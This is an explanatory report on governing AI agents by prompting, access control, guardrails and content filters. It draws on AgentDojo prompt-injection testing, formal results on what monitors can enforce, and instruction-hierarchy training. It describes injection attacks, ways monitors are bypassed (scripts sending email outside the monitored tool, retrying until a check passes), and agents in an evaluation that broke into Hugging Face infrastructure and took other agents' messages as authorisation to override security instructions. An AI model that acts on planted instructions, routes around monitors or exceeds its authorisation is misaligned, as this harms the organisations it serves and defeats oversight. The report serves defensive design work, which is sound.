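# Prompting, access control, guardrails and content filtering as ways of governing AI agents: what each can enforce and where each falls short

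## What are the four mechanisms, and what are they meant to govern?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, step by step. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that responds to text with text. A tool is an operation that other software performs at the model's request, such as searching a database, editing a file, making a payment or sending an email. Organisations now use agents to answer customers, write software and prepare reports, and they govern these agents mainly in four ways. They write instructions into the prompt (the text the model reads), restrict the agent's access to tools and data, check the actions it proposes (these checks are called guardrails), and filter the content that passes in and out. Some researchers and vendors argue for a further kind of check, a history-aware monitor, which sits outside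 the agent and judges each proposed action against a record of the agent's past actions.

How well each mechanism can enforce a rule on an agent depends largely on how much information about the agent's activity the mechanism has when it operates, and on whether it can block an action or only make it less likely.

### Agents, runs and rules

There is no consensus on what counts as an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes for organisations deploying agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, the programmer fixes the order of the steps in code (write an outline, check the outline, write the document) and the model carries out each step. In an agent, the model chooses the next step based on the last result. The programmer Simon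 Willison (2025) heard a shorter definition at an Anthropic workshop: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". IMDA describes most agents in companies as hybrids, with some steps fixed in code and some left to the model.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop. The organisation's application sends the model the user's request, with a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model replies with either an answer or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, or until something else, such as a length limit, ends it. OpenAI documents the same loop for its models.

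The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic puts it. Ordinary software sits between the model's request and the action, and it can block the request. But some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and code execution, run on the provider's servers, and several calls can go through before the organisation's application receives any reply, so a check inside that application comes too late to stop them.

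A run, or execution path, is the ordered record of an agent's steps on one task, including each step's inputs and outputs. A step can be a call to the model, a call to a tool, or a handoff of a subtask to another agent, which then produces its own run. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) mentions runs of a handful of steps and runs of thousands. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops the kind of software the paper argues for. Its definitions are still useful.

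Two runs of the same task can differ. A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, so the same input can lead to different requests. Tools return current data, which may have changed since the last run, as when new email has arrived in an inbox. Each result is then added to the context, the text on which the model bases its next request, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run. An agent preparing a quarterly report might only query the accounts in one run, but in the next also fetch competitors' prices from the web and email the result to someone. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour in advance, because there is no single behaviour to verify.

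A rule, or policy, specifies which actions an agent must not take and in which circumstances. Some rules depend only on the action. In an example from Microsoft, an email agent must not write to recipients outside the company, so the recipient's address is enough to apply the rule. Other rules are history-dependent, meaning that they allow or forbid the same action depending on what happened earlier in the run. In another Microsoft example, an agent can safely use its credential for the chat service Slack to post a meeting summary, but the credential becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Kaptein and colleagues treat such rules formally as functions of the run so far and the proposed next action.

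### The four mechanisms

| Mechanism | What it acts on | When it acts | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | Before the model proposes an action | The organisation writes the instructions; the model applies them |
| Access control | The agent's use of tools, data and networks | When the software offers tools to the model, or when a call arrives | Software outside the model: the application, the operating system, or the system that holds the data |
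| Guardrail | A proposed action and its inputs | After the model's request and before execution | The agent's own software, or a service beside it |
| Content filter | The content of a single message or document | When text enters or leaves the model or a tool | A classifier or pattern matcher, in the application or outside it |

Most prompting happens in the system prompt, standing text that describes the agent's role and the limits on its conduct. Only the model applies these instructions, and Microsoft points out that they share one stream with user input, retrieved content and tool results, some of which an attacker may have written.

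Access control is the oldest of the four, and its simplest form is a list. Kaptein and colleagues model it as a lookup of whether an agent may take a given kind of action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, applies such a list in two ways. If an administrator denies a whole tool, the software removes it from the model's context. If the administrator denies only certain uses, such as shell commands that begin with `rm` (which delete files), the tool stays available and the software blocks matching calls. Different layers can enforce these restrictions. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code distinguishes permission rules, which run inside the agent program's own process, from the sandbox, a closed-off environment that the operating system imposes on shell commands and any programs they start.

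The line between access control and guardrails is partly a matter of convention, since a permission rule that checks the text of a command is close to a guardrail. Below, a standing grant or refusal counts as access control, and a judgement on a particular proposed action counts as a guardrail.

People in the field use "guardrail" for almost any restraint on an AI system. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) applies the word to technical, procedural and ethical boundaries, including human oversight. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) counts the training of the model as one type. In *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse), guardrails can work before, during or after the model's computation. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page for developers, describes three kinds,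 which check the user's input, the final output and tool calls. *From Shield to Target* (2026) uses the sense that fits agents best, a runtime monitor that evaluates the agent's context before an action executes. Below, "guardrail" means a check on an agent's proposed actions that runs inside the agent's software or beside it. OpenAI's tool guardrails fit this definition when they check a call before it executes. Its input and output guardrails count here as content filters when they judge a single text.

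Guardrails also differ in how they make decisions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes neural guardrails, which use a trained model, from symbolic ones, which apply explicit rules. Many systems combine the two, for example by having a language model write code that later runs the checks.

A content filter checks a piece of text for things like personal data, hate speech or signs of an attack. Microsoft's specification for agent controls has eight points at which software can intervene, and a filter could work at several of them, such as the user's input, a tool's output before the model reads it, or the final response. Microsoft adds that such classifiers often receive the text in isolation, without information about which tool is about to run.

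Kaptein and colleagues argue that human approval is better understood as a step that another mechanism can require than as a fifth mechanism. OpenAI's toolkit works this way. A developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model requests that tool, the run pauses, a person or a policy approves or rejects the pending call, and the run resumes from its saved state. Something else still has to determine which calls pause and what the reviewer sees.

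### Enforcement and influence

Organisations make some choices at design time, before any run starts, such as which tools the agent gets, what its system prompt contains and which tasks it may take on. Runtime controls act during a run. IMDA recommends limiting the agent's access to tools and external systems at the planning stage and monitoring it continuously after deployment, since nobody can anticipate every risk upfront. The four mechanisms can span both stages. An administrator sets permissions at design time, and the software applies them at each call. A guardrail applies criteria at runtime that somebody fixed beforehand. The distinction between design time and runtime matters less than what a rule depends on. Software can check that an agent has a documented owner before the task begins, because that requirement concerns only the agent, but it can check a rule that depends on earlier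 steps only after those steps have happened.

Enforcement prevents a forbidden action, while influence makes it less likely and a log records it afterwards. Anthropic makes this distinction for its own product, Claude Code, which enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt "shape what Claude tries to do" but don't change what the software permits. An instruction never to email customer data without approval will probably reduce the number of such emails, but the prompt can't block one if the model requests it anyway.

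The same guardrail can enforce a rule in one installation and only encourage compliance in another, depending on how it is connected to the agent. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary when the agent calls the check and can skip the call, and enforced when no proposed action can execute without going through the check. Software that receives only the logs can raise an alarm but can't prevent an action. Timing also matters, because a check that runs in parallel with the agent may finish after the agent has started work. OpenAI's toolkit lets a developer run an input check this way to save time, or run it to completion before the agent starts.

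### Prompt injection and AgentDojo

Agents can break rules by mistake or because someone deliberately causes them to. One way to cause this is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent that monitors a mailbox. An attacker needs only the agent's email address, not access to the agent, to send it a phishing email containing instructions to download malware. The agent reads the email as part of its ordinary work, and the model follows the instructions.

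The weakness comes from the loop. Tool results enter the same context as the organisation's own instructions, and language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues explain in *AgentDojo* (2024). (They also speak of direct injection, where the user's own input overrides the system prompt. The mailbox case is the indirect kind, and the one that matters most for agents working on other people's documents.)

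They built the test environment AgentDojo to measure this, and researchers still use it widely. It simulates four settings with 74 tools between them: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. The agent receives one of 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill. The test then plants an attacker's instruction, such as to send the attacker a security code, where outside text would normally appear, for instance in an email body. Pairing user tasks with attacker goals gave 629 cases in the first version; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number at over 900. Ordinary code checks the result, such as whether the email was sent or the money moved, because an injection might fool a language model acting as judge.

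The benchmark produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task correctly and without side effects from the attack. The attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved. To test a guardrail, researchers place it just before tool execution and measure both task success and attack success, as in *StepGuard* (2026), because a guardrail that blocked everything would score perfectly on attacks but be useless. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in the same four settings. An important limit for organisations is that the attack success rate counts only attackers' goals, so it excludes cases where an agent breaks its own organisation's rules with no attacker involved.

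### Three runs of an office agent

For example, an organisation might have an office agent that can read files and send email. It sets one rule, that the agent may not send email outside the company after reading a restricted file unless a manager approves after the reading.

- Run A: the agent reads a price list and emails a client. The rule allows this.
- Run B: the agent reads a restricted deal file and sends the same email. The rule forbids this.
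- Run C: the agent reads the deal file, obtains a manager's approval and sends the same email. The rule allows this.

The last call is identical in all three runs: the same tool, the same recipient, the same text.

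## Which rules can a check enforce if it sees only part of the run?

Only run B of the office agent's three runs breaks the rule, and a check that receives only the last call can't identify it. More generally, no such check can enforce a history-dependent rule. The proof is short, and easier to follow with Kaptein and colleagues' notation for what a check might receive.

### The policy function

Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function, `π(A, P, s*, Σ)`. It returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. It has four inputs:

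- `A` is the agent, with whatever the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
- `P` is the run so far, up to the last completed step.
- `s*` is the proposed action, meaning its type and its input. Its output doesn't exist yet.
- `Σ` (sigma) is state shared across all the organisation's agents, such as a record of which agents have read which categories of data.

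The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor who has the same four inputs can reproduce any past decision.

Rules differ in which inputs they need. The documented-owner rule needs only `A`. A rule that high-risk agents need approval before any external action needs `A`, `P` and `s*`. An information barrier between a bank's advisory agents and its trading agents needs all four, because one agent may read the deal data and another may act on it, and the breach isn't visible in either run alone.

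In this scheme, access control is a policy function that checks only whether the type of the proposed action is on the agent's list, returning 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't. It doesn't use the run so far, the shared state or the details of the call, such as who the recipient is or what the email contains. Many real systems use somewhat more information. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes authorisation systems such as Cedar, in which a policy can also use attributes that arrive with the request. Such a policy can refuse any single transfer above 10 credits, but it can't cap the total transferred because the earlier transfers don't arrive with the request.

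Prompting does not fit the paper's framework, because an instruction only influences what the model proposes and never returns a verdict on the proposed action. The paper's abstract lists prompt instructions among the framework's special cases, but the body concludes that "prompting is not a case at all", which is correct by the paper's own definitions.

The paper's main claim is that neither prompting nor access restrictions can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. For access control, this follows from logic alone. The paper includes no experiments, and two of its authors have ties to Kyvvu, whose product it describes. Both would be serious weaknesses if the main claim were empirical.

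### Two situations with the same view

A check's view is the information it receives when it decides whether to block an action. The decision depends only on this view, so if two situations give the check the same view, it makes the same decision in both. It therefore can't correctly enforce a rule that allows the action in one situation and forbids it in the other. It will either block the action where it is allowed or let it through where it is forbidden.

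This proof holds however the check works, so it also applies to a larger model, a longer list of rules or a vote among several checks if they all work from the same part of the run.

Blocking at random doesn't help either. Suppose the check blocks with probability q whenever it receives this view. It then misses the forbidden action with probability 1 − q and wrongly blocks the allowed one with probability q, so its miss rate and false-block rate always sum to 1. A check with q = 0.9 misses 10% of the forbidden actions but also stops 90% of the allowed ones.

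These rates understate the risk from an agent, because it can try again after a refusal. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of retrying when a check wrongly admits 5% of forbidden proposals. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one forbidden proposal gets through is 0.40 after ten proposals and 0.92 after fifty. This can happen without an attacker if the agent keeps proposing variants until one passes. Retrying doesn't help the agent if the check always gives the same verdict on the same kind of proposal.

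*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves a related result about whole runs. If clean and compromised runs give a monitor the same sequence of views, it raises the alarm equally often on both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Storing and reprocessing more of the same transcript doesn't help, because the monitor needs evidence from outside it.

One published test shows what a check can miss without the run's history. In *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), an engine without memory received 500 requests, each valid on its own, and approved all of them. The paper's own system, which keeps a record of the run, escalated after 3 actions, began refusing after 11, and let only 2 of the 500 execute autonomously. The data are synthetic, and the test comes from the paper that proposes the better-performing system. *Agent Control Protocol* also notes that any engine without memory would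 approve all 500 by construction.

The same-view argument has a limit that Kaptein and colleagues don't address. A check that sees too little of the run can still prevent a forbidden action if it's allowed to block many permitted ones too. For example, blocking every external email stops run B. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) calls a gate sound if it lets nothing forbidden through, and transparent if it never stops or alters a compliant run. A check that receives the same view in an allowed and a forbidden situation can be sound or transparent, but not both. So access control can't enforce the office rule exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule that includes it. The stricter rule blocks nothing useful if the organisation's agent has no need to email outsiders.

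### Views that carry partial evidence

In practice, what a check sees is rarely identical in runs that follow a rule and runs that break it. For example, an email that the agent writes after reading a restricted file will often contain some trace of the file. How much does such a trace help a check enforce the rule?

Whether a check can enforce a rule depends on how much its view, the part of the run it sees, differs between forbidden and allowed cases. The total variation distance, D, measures this difference. It is the largest gap, over all sets of possible views, between the probability of seeing a view from the set in a forbidden case and the probability of seeing one in an allowed case. D is 0 when forbidden and allowed cases produce each view equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same view.

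Now let b(v) be the probability that the check blocks when it receives view v. The average of b over the allowed cases is the false-block rate, F. The average of b over the forbidden cases is 1 − M, where M is the miss rate. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

`F + M = 1 − (average of b over forbidden cases − average of b over allowed cases)`

Since b always lies between 0 and 1, the difference in brackets can't be larger than D. Therefore

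`F + M ≥ 1 − D`

When D = 0, the bound reduces to the same-view result that the errors sum to at least 1. When D = 1, the bound allows any error rates, and a perfect check is possible.

Wan and colleagues prove this inequality for any gate that admits or refuses proposed actions. Their paper is a draft and contains only theory, but the proof is three lines long and easy to check. The proof also covers a gate that can probe its surroundings before deciding, where D is then the distance under the best available probing. They credit the case D = 0 to 1988 work on automatic control by Lin and Wonham, among others.

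Suppose a project's code name appears in 70% of forbidden emails and 5% of allowed ones, and the check can detect only whether the name is there. D is then 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, so the error rates sum to at least 0.35. Blocking every email that contains the name reaches this bound, because it misses 30% of forbidden emails and blocks 5% of allowed ones. If 10 of every 1,000 emails are forbidden, this check stops 7 of them, misses 3 and blocks about 50 allowed ones.

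An organisation might want the check to miss only 1 violation in 10 instead of 3. The check can achieve this only by also blocking a random two thirds of the emails without the code name, because it has no way to tell them apart. The false-block rate then rises from 5% to about 68%. When a check sees too little of the run, tightening its threshold tends to prevent some violations with few false blocks at first, but preventing each further violation then means blocking many legitimate actions.

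Ray gives the whole trade-off between false blocks and misses, while the bound above gives only the lowest possible sum of the two rates. For any fixed information, each tolerated miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate, and no rule, combination of checks or wrapper around them can do better with the same information. (The result applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem about the best statistical test.) More information never makes the trade-off worse, but it helps only if it better separates forbidden from allowed cases at the miss rate in question. For example, a guardrail that receives the agent's full configuration file as well as the call may do no better on the office rule.

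Ray's result assumes that the check doesn't change the cases it judges, but with agents it often does. Ray reran an agent on 389 paired test cases with and without a gate, and found 34 attacks that succeeded only without the gate and 5 that succeeded only with it. The gate helped overall, but an organisation can't use error rates measured on a fixed collection of runs to predict exactly what will happen once blocking begins.

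### What each mechanism can distinguish in runs A, B and C

In run A, the agent reads only a price list. In run B, it reads the restricted deal file. In run C, it reads the deal file and then gets a manager's approval. The table shows what different views of the run allow at the moment of the final email.

| The check receives | Runs it can't tell apart | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the type of action (simple access control) | A, B and C | Allow all three or block all three |
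| The full call, with recipient and text (a guardrail without history) | A, B and C | Allow all three or block all three |
| The text of the email (a content filter) | A, B and C | Allow all three or block all three |
| The call, and whether the agent has read a restricted file | B and C | Allow A, then err on B or on C |
| The call, and whether a manager has approved | A and B | Allow C, then err on A or on B |
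| The call, and both events in order (a history-aware monitor) | None | Apply the rule |

The content filter does better if the email quotes the deal file, but not if the agent paraphrases it. A quote gives the filter partial evidence, as a code name does for the check that looks for one.

A guardrail's row depends entirely on what the developer passes to it. A guardrail that gets only the tool name and its inputs has no more access to the run's history than a permission list does. If it gets the whole conversation, it has the information it needs to apply the rule, so it counts here as a history-aware monitor, even if its vendor calls it something else.

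Prompting isn't in the table because it involves no check. The model's context contains the instruction, the deal file and the manager's reply, at least while the run is short enough to fit. That is more information than any of the checks in the first five rows has, but prompting provides no component that can refuse the call. Access control can refuse it, but has no history to base the refusal on.

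If an organisation can't let the check see more of the run, Wan and colleagues identify three options that don't depend on resolving the ambiguity during the run, and all three apply to the office example. The organisation can remove the agent's access to restricted files, so that run B never arises. It can permit only actions that are acceptable in every run the check can't rule out, such as saving a draft instead of sending the email. Or it can hand the case to a separately trusted fallback, in this example a person. All three make the agent less useful, but unlike a classifier that guesses from the text of the email, they don't rely on information the check lacks.

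### Necessary information is not always sufficient

A check that sees enough to distinguish allowed from forbidden cases can still decide wrongly, especially if it is a language model. Ray tested this with 123 task plans from AgentDojo. He took the final call of each plan and built two versions in which the action and the instruction behind it were byte-identical. Only the source of the instruction differed: it came either from the user, whom the agent should obey, or from a tool's output, which the agent shouldn't obey. He had language models judge both versions and counted how often they rated the unauthorised one as more suspicious, with ties counting as half.

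A judge that receives only the action scores 0.5 on this test by design, because the two actions in each pair are the same. Ray also gave the judges the context, which showed the source of the instruction. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) then scored 0.967. One with 3 billion scored 0.561, and one with half a billion scored exactly 0.5, the same as without context. Only the largest model made good use of the information. The test isolates a single fact in constructed pairs, so the 0.967 isn't an estimate of how that model would perform in deployment.

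A monitor can also see the entire run and still lack the decisive fact. *The Agent Knew* (2026) considers pairs of worlds that share a task, tools and random seed but differ in one fact. Until that fact appears in something the agent reads, the agent's context is the same in both worlds, so a monitor that reads all of the context, and even the model's internal activations, can distinguish them no better than chance. The paper concludes that the check needs a second channel to fetch the fact before the action goes ahead.

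This problem is common in offices. The label "restricted" may exist only in the document system and not in the file the agent reads. A monitor with a perfect transcript of run B would then see the agent open a file called something like "Project Alder summary" and email a client, but it would have to look up the label to detect that the file was restricted. Similarly, the transcript won't show an approval that a manager gives by telephone.

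### How much does a check have to remember?

A check that judges actions against the run so far can enforce many rules with almost no memory, and it doesn't need to store or reread the whole run.

The classic analysis is by Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He studied mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule, a class that includes firewalls and most of the protection built into operating systems. He showed that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if it satisfies three conditions:

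- Each run complies or fails on its own, without reference to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

A check that sees only part of the run can enforce the office rule, because sending an unapproved email breaks that rule no matter what happens next. The check can't enforce a rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service, because at any given moment the customer may still receive it later.

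Schneider represents a safety property as an automaton, a machine with a set of states and fixed transitions between them. The automaton for his first example, a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file, has two states. It starts in "no file read", which permits every step, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. "File read" permits every step except sending, for which it has no transition. The monitor checks each step against the automaton before the program takes it. If there is a transition for the step, the monitor updates the state and lets the step proceed. Otherwise, it terminates the program.

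The office rule needs one more transition, for the manager's approval, and no more states:

| Current state | Agent reads a restricted file | Manager approves | Agent emails an outsider | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Move to Restricted | Stay in Clear | Allow | Allow |
| Restricted | Stay in Restricted | Move to Clear | Refuse | Allow |

In run A, the automaton stays in Clear, so the email goes out. In run B, reading the deal file moves it to Restricted, and the monitor blocks the email. In run C, the approval moves it back to Clear, so the email goes out. In a fourth run, D, the manager approves first, and the agent then reads the deal file and tries to send the email. The early approval leaves the automaton in Clear, the reading moves it to Restricted, and the monitor blocks the email. This is correct because the rule requires approval after the reading. The automaton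 needs only one bit of memory, however long the run is.

Schneider's monitor terminates the program, whereas most agent software refuses the call and lets the run continue. He concluded that a monitor that can choose to notify the program instead of terminating it could enforce exactly the same rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that a gate that refuses a booking can prevent a wrong action but can't make the agent take the right one, so the remaining failures are omissions. In run B, an agent whose email the monitor refuses might ask the manager for approval, which would turn the run into run C, or it might give up.

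Other rules need more than one bit of memory, but usually not much more. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents a monitor that runs inside the operating system's kernel and stores one bit for each condition about past events. Rules about totals need counters. In one of Ray's examples, an assistant may not transfer more than a fixed sum to any recipient in a day, which requires a running total for each recipient and day. Some safety properties would need memory that grows without limit, but Schneider observed that the rules organisations care about don't seem to be among them.

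Schneider's result sets an upper limit by showing that rules outside the class can't be enforced. Ray proves a matching result for agents, whose actions often can't be undone. A gate that decides before each action can enforce a rule exactly, meaning soundly and transparently, if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which runs are still compliant. As in the table above, the gate follows the automaton and refuses exactly the actions that would take the run into a violation. The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any factual question the rule depends on, such as whether an email contains personal data. Richer memory also makes rules harder for their writers to analyse. If rules can use two counters that go up and down, no program can determine in every case whether a given rule would ever block anything.

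These results rest on assumptions about the monitor's surroundings that are hard to meet for agents. Schneider requires that the monitor can stop the program, that the program can't alter the monitor's state, and that the monitor's input is correct and complete. For an office agent, completeness is the assumption most likely to fail. A rule about sending holds only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending, and Schneider warned that some of the ways may lie "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent that can run code can send an email from a script without calling the email tool. The automaton then receives a step labelled "run script", which has a transition in either state, and lets it through.

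### Remembering what happened, but not in which order

Many designs fall between keeping no memory and keeping a full record of the run. The most natural is a checklist of what has happened so far. Fong, in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (2004), worked out exactly what such a checklist can and can't enforce.

He defines a shallow history automaton, whose state is the set of all events the monitor has granted so far. A rule's designer chooses only which events the monitor grants for each set. Since a set has no order or repetitions, it records that the agent has done something, but not when or how many times.

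That is enough to enforce several well-known rules. One is the Chinese Wall rule, under which a consultant who has seen one company's data may not see a competitor's. Another classifies programs by what they do, so a program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files. Both rules depend on what has been accessed, regardless of the order.

Fong proves, however, that a monitor that keeps only a checklist of past events can enforce fewer rules than one that keeps a full record. Consider a rule that permits only two sequences of events, a-b-c-d and b-a-d-c, along with their beginnings. After either a-b or b-a, the monitor holds the same set, {a, b}. It has to grant c to permit the first sequence and d to permit the second, so it also permits a-b-d-c, which the rule forbids. This is the same-view argument applied to what the monitor stores instead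 of what it receives.

The office rule has this problem. In run C the agent reads the deal file before the manager approves the email, and in run D it reads the file afterwards. Both runs leave the same two entries on the checklist, "restricted file read" and "manager approved". The rule allows the email in run C and forbids it in run D, so a monitor with a checklist must get one of them wrong. The order matters in practice because a manager who approves an email about a price list on Monday hasn't approved the disclosure of a deal that the agent reads about on Tuesday.

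Fong generalises the point. If one monitor's memory distinguishes every pair of histories that another's does, and some further pairs too, then the first monitor can enforce every rule that the second can, and at least one that the second can't. Monitors with no memory, including simple access control, are at the bottom of this ordering, and monitors that keep the full history are at the top.

There are two simple ways to repair the checklist. The first is to erase selected entries. Fong shows that a monitor that does this can enforce rules that an ordinary checklist can't. For the office rule, it would erase "manager approved" every time the agent reads a restricted file, so that an approval counts only if it came after the most recent reading. This enforces the office rule, but no scheme of erasing can enforce every safety property. The second way is to number the events. If each entry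 includes its position in the sequence, the checklist contains the full history and can enforce every rule that a monitor with a complete record can.

Software that governs agents can easily make this mistake. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that a monitor keep a few values for each task instead of the full run, including the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read and a yes-or-no flag for whether approval has been given. They are right that these values are enough to enforce their own approval rule exactly, because that rule depends only on whether an approval appears anywhere in the run. Under the office rule, a monitor using the same two values would let run D through unless it reset the flag each time the agent read a restricted file.

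## How far can instructions in the prompt bind an agent?

The office agent's model usually has the information it needs to apply the office rule, but prompting depends on the model using that information correctly every time. Models mostly do, but measurements from 2026 show large differences between models and between kinds of rule, and even at a low failure rate, failures accumulate over many actions.

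### How a system prompt affects the next action

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on all the text in its context, and the software picks one. Tool requests are also made of tokens, and the system prompt is part of the context, so a rule in the system prompt makes some requests more likely and others less likely. Suppose that in run B the office agent would request to send the email 95 times in 100 without the rule, and 2 times in 100 with it. That is a large improvement, but in those 2 cases the application receives an ordinary request and sends the email.

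Many models write out their reasoning before they act and often mention the rule there. This reasoning becomes part of the context and further changes the probabilities, but no separate step checks the finished request against the rule.

However, a prompt can express any rule that a person can put into words. The office rule takes one sentence in a prompt, though software needs an automaton to enforce it. One sentence is also enough for a rule such as "offer a refund only if the customer's explanation is plausible", which would be very hard to write as a table of states and transitions.

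### Training models to rank instructions

To keep later text from cancelling a system prompt, model developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in the context. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) describes the ranking that OpenAI uses. System messages from the model's provider come first, then developer messages from whoever builds the application, then user messages, then tool results. An organisation that deploys an agent usually writes at the developer level, although people commonly call its text the system prompt too.

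The definition starts with every response the model could give. The highest-ranking instructions narrow this set to the responses that comply with them, and each lower rank narrows it further. If an instruction would leave no response, the model should ignore it. For example, if the developer bans external email and the user asks for a summary in French and an email to a client, the model should write the French summary and not send the email.

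The more levels an instruction hierarchy has, the more relations between levels the model must learn. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, including a separate one for each user's settings, so ten pairs of levels can conflict.

Training uses many examples of conflict. In a simple version, from *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), another model rewrites half of the user prompts so that they contradict the system prompt, and the model in training earns a reward for resolving the contradiction correctly. Guo and colleagues generate the conflicts during training:

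1. They write a task with a simple high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response complies.
2. An attacking model writes a lower-ranking message meant to cause a violation, tries it on the current version of the model, and revises it using the result.
3. The model in training answers the final message several times, and the program's verdicts determine its rewards.

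Some of the tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. Without these requests, the model could score well by refusing everything.

This training raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of robustness. On a fixed internal set of prompt injections, the score rose from 44% to 100%. But the training also slightly lowered the share of comparisons that the model's answers won against those of an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

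Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that earlier training sets, including OpenAI's, contain conflicts over constraints, such as a word limit that the user tries to lift, but not conflicts between two whole tasks. For example, the system message asks the model to put tags around the user's message, while the user's message asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The researchers trained two small models on 9,544 pairs of competing tasks and measured performance under conflict as a share of performance without conflict. This share rose by 34.3 percentage points for one model and 19.4 for the other, on tests that resembled real use much more than the training examples did. The researchers didn't test attacks designed against the trained models.

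### One channel for rules and data

Even after hierarchy training, rules and untrusted text still share one context. The labels that distinguish a system message from a tool result are part of the model's input, and the model has learned only from examples to treat the two differently.

An attacker who keeps trying can therefore still find text that works. Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against their improved model, which they left unchanged. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but it succeeded more often as it trained. The improved model's perfect score on the fixed set of injections shows that it resists those injections, but is weaker evidence that it would resist new ones.

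The ranking also doesn't settle what is true. Suppose the office agent reads a file containing the sentence "The manager approved this email at 10:40." This is a claim that the rule's exception applies, and the model has to judge whether to believe it. The ranking doesn't help because the sentence isn't an instruction and contradicts nothing in the system prompt. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in an evaluation broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Drawing on OpenAI's account, Chen and colleagues report that some of the agents took messages from other agents as authorisation to override the security instructions in their system messages.

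### How often models obey when instructions conflict

The broadest recent measurement is *IH-Benchmark* (2026). McCauley, Kan and Martin, who work for the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios, five times each. In some scenarios the user asks for something the system prompt forbids, and in others a tool result contains an instruction that the user never gave. Programs check the responses, with help from a language model when a criterion depends on meaning.

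On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time when the user's instructions conflicted with it, and kept to the user's task 69.6% of the time when a tool result conflicted with it. Individual models' overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular agent. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in the tool results, while Qwen 3 235B-A22B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), resisted 5.4%. The scenarios come from fixed templates, so a determined attacker might still succeed against a model with a perfect score.

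The results by kind of rule are more useful for choosing a mechanism:

| Rule in the system prompt | Average compliance when the user pushes against it |
|---|---|
| Don't disparage a company or product | 96.4% |
| Stay within the permitted topics | 97.1% |
| Don't call one particular tool | 89.5% |
| Call no tools except certain ones | 70.4% |
| Call no tools at all | 53.2% |

Models did best on rules about topic and attitude, which are hard to express in code, and worst on a total ban on tools. GPT-5.4 was an exception, scoring 100% on all the rules about which tools it may call. But an organisation gains nothing by relying on the prompt for a total ban, because an administrator can enforce one by not giving the agent any tools.

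The wording of an instruction also affects how often models follow it. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance on a matched set of scenarios rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A stricter version, which also prescribed the exact refusal, scored 85.0%. To pass under that version, a response had to follow the rule and use the prescribed refusal, so the lower score doesn't show that the models broke the original rule more often.

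### Rules that the agent reads during its work

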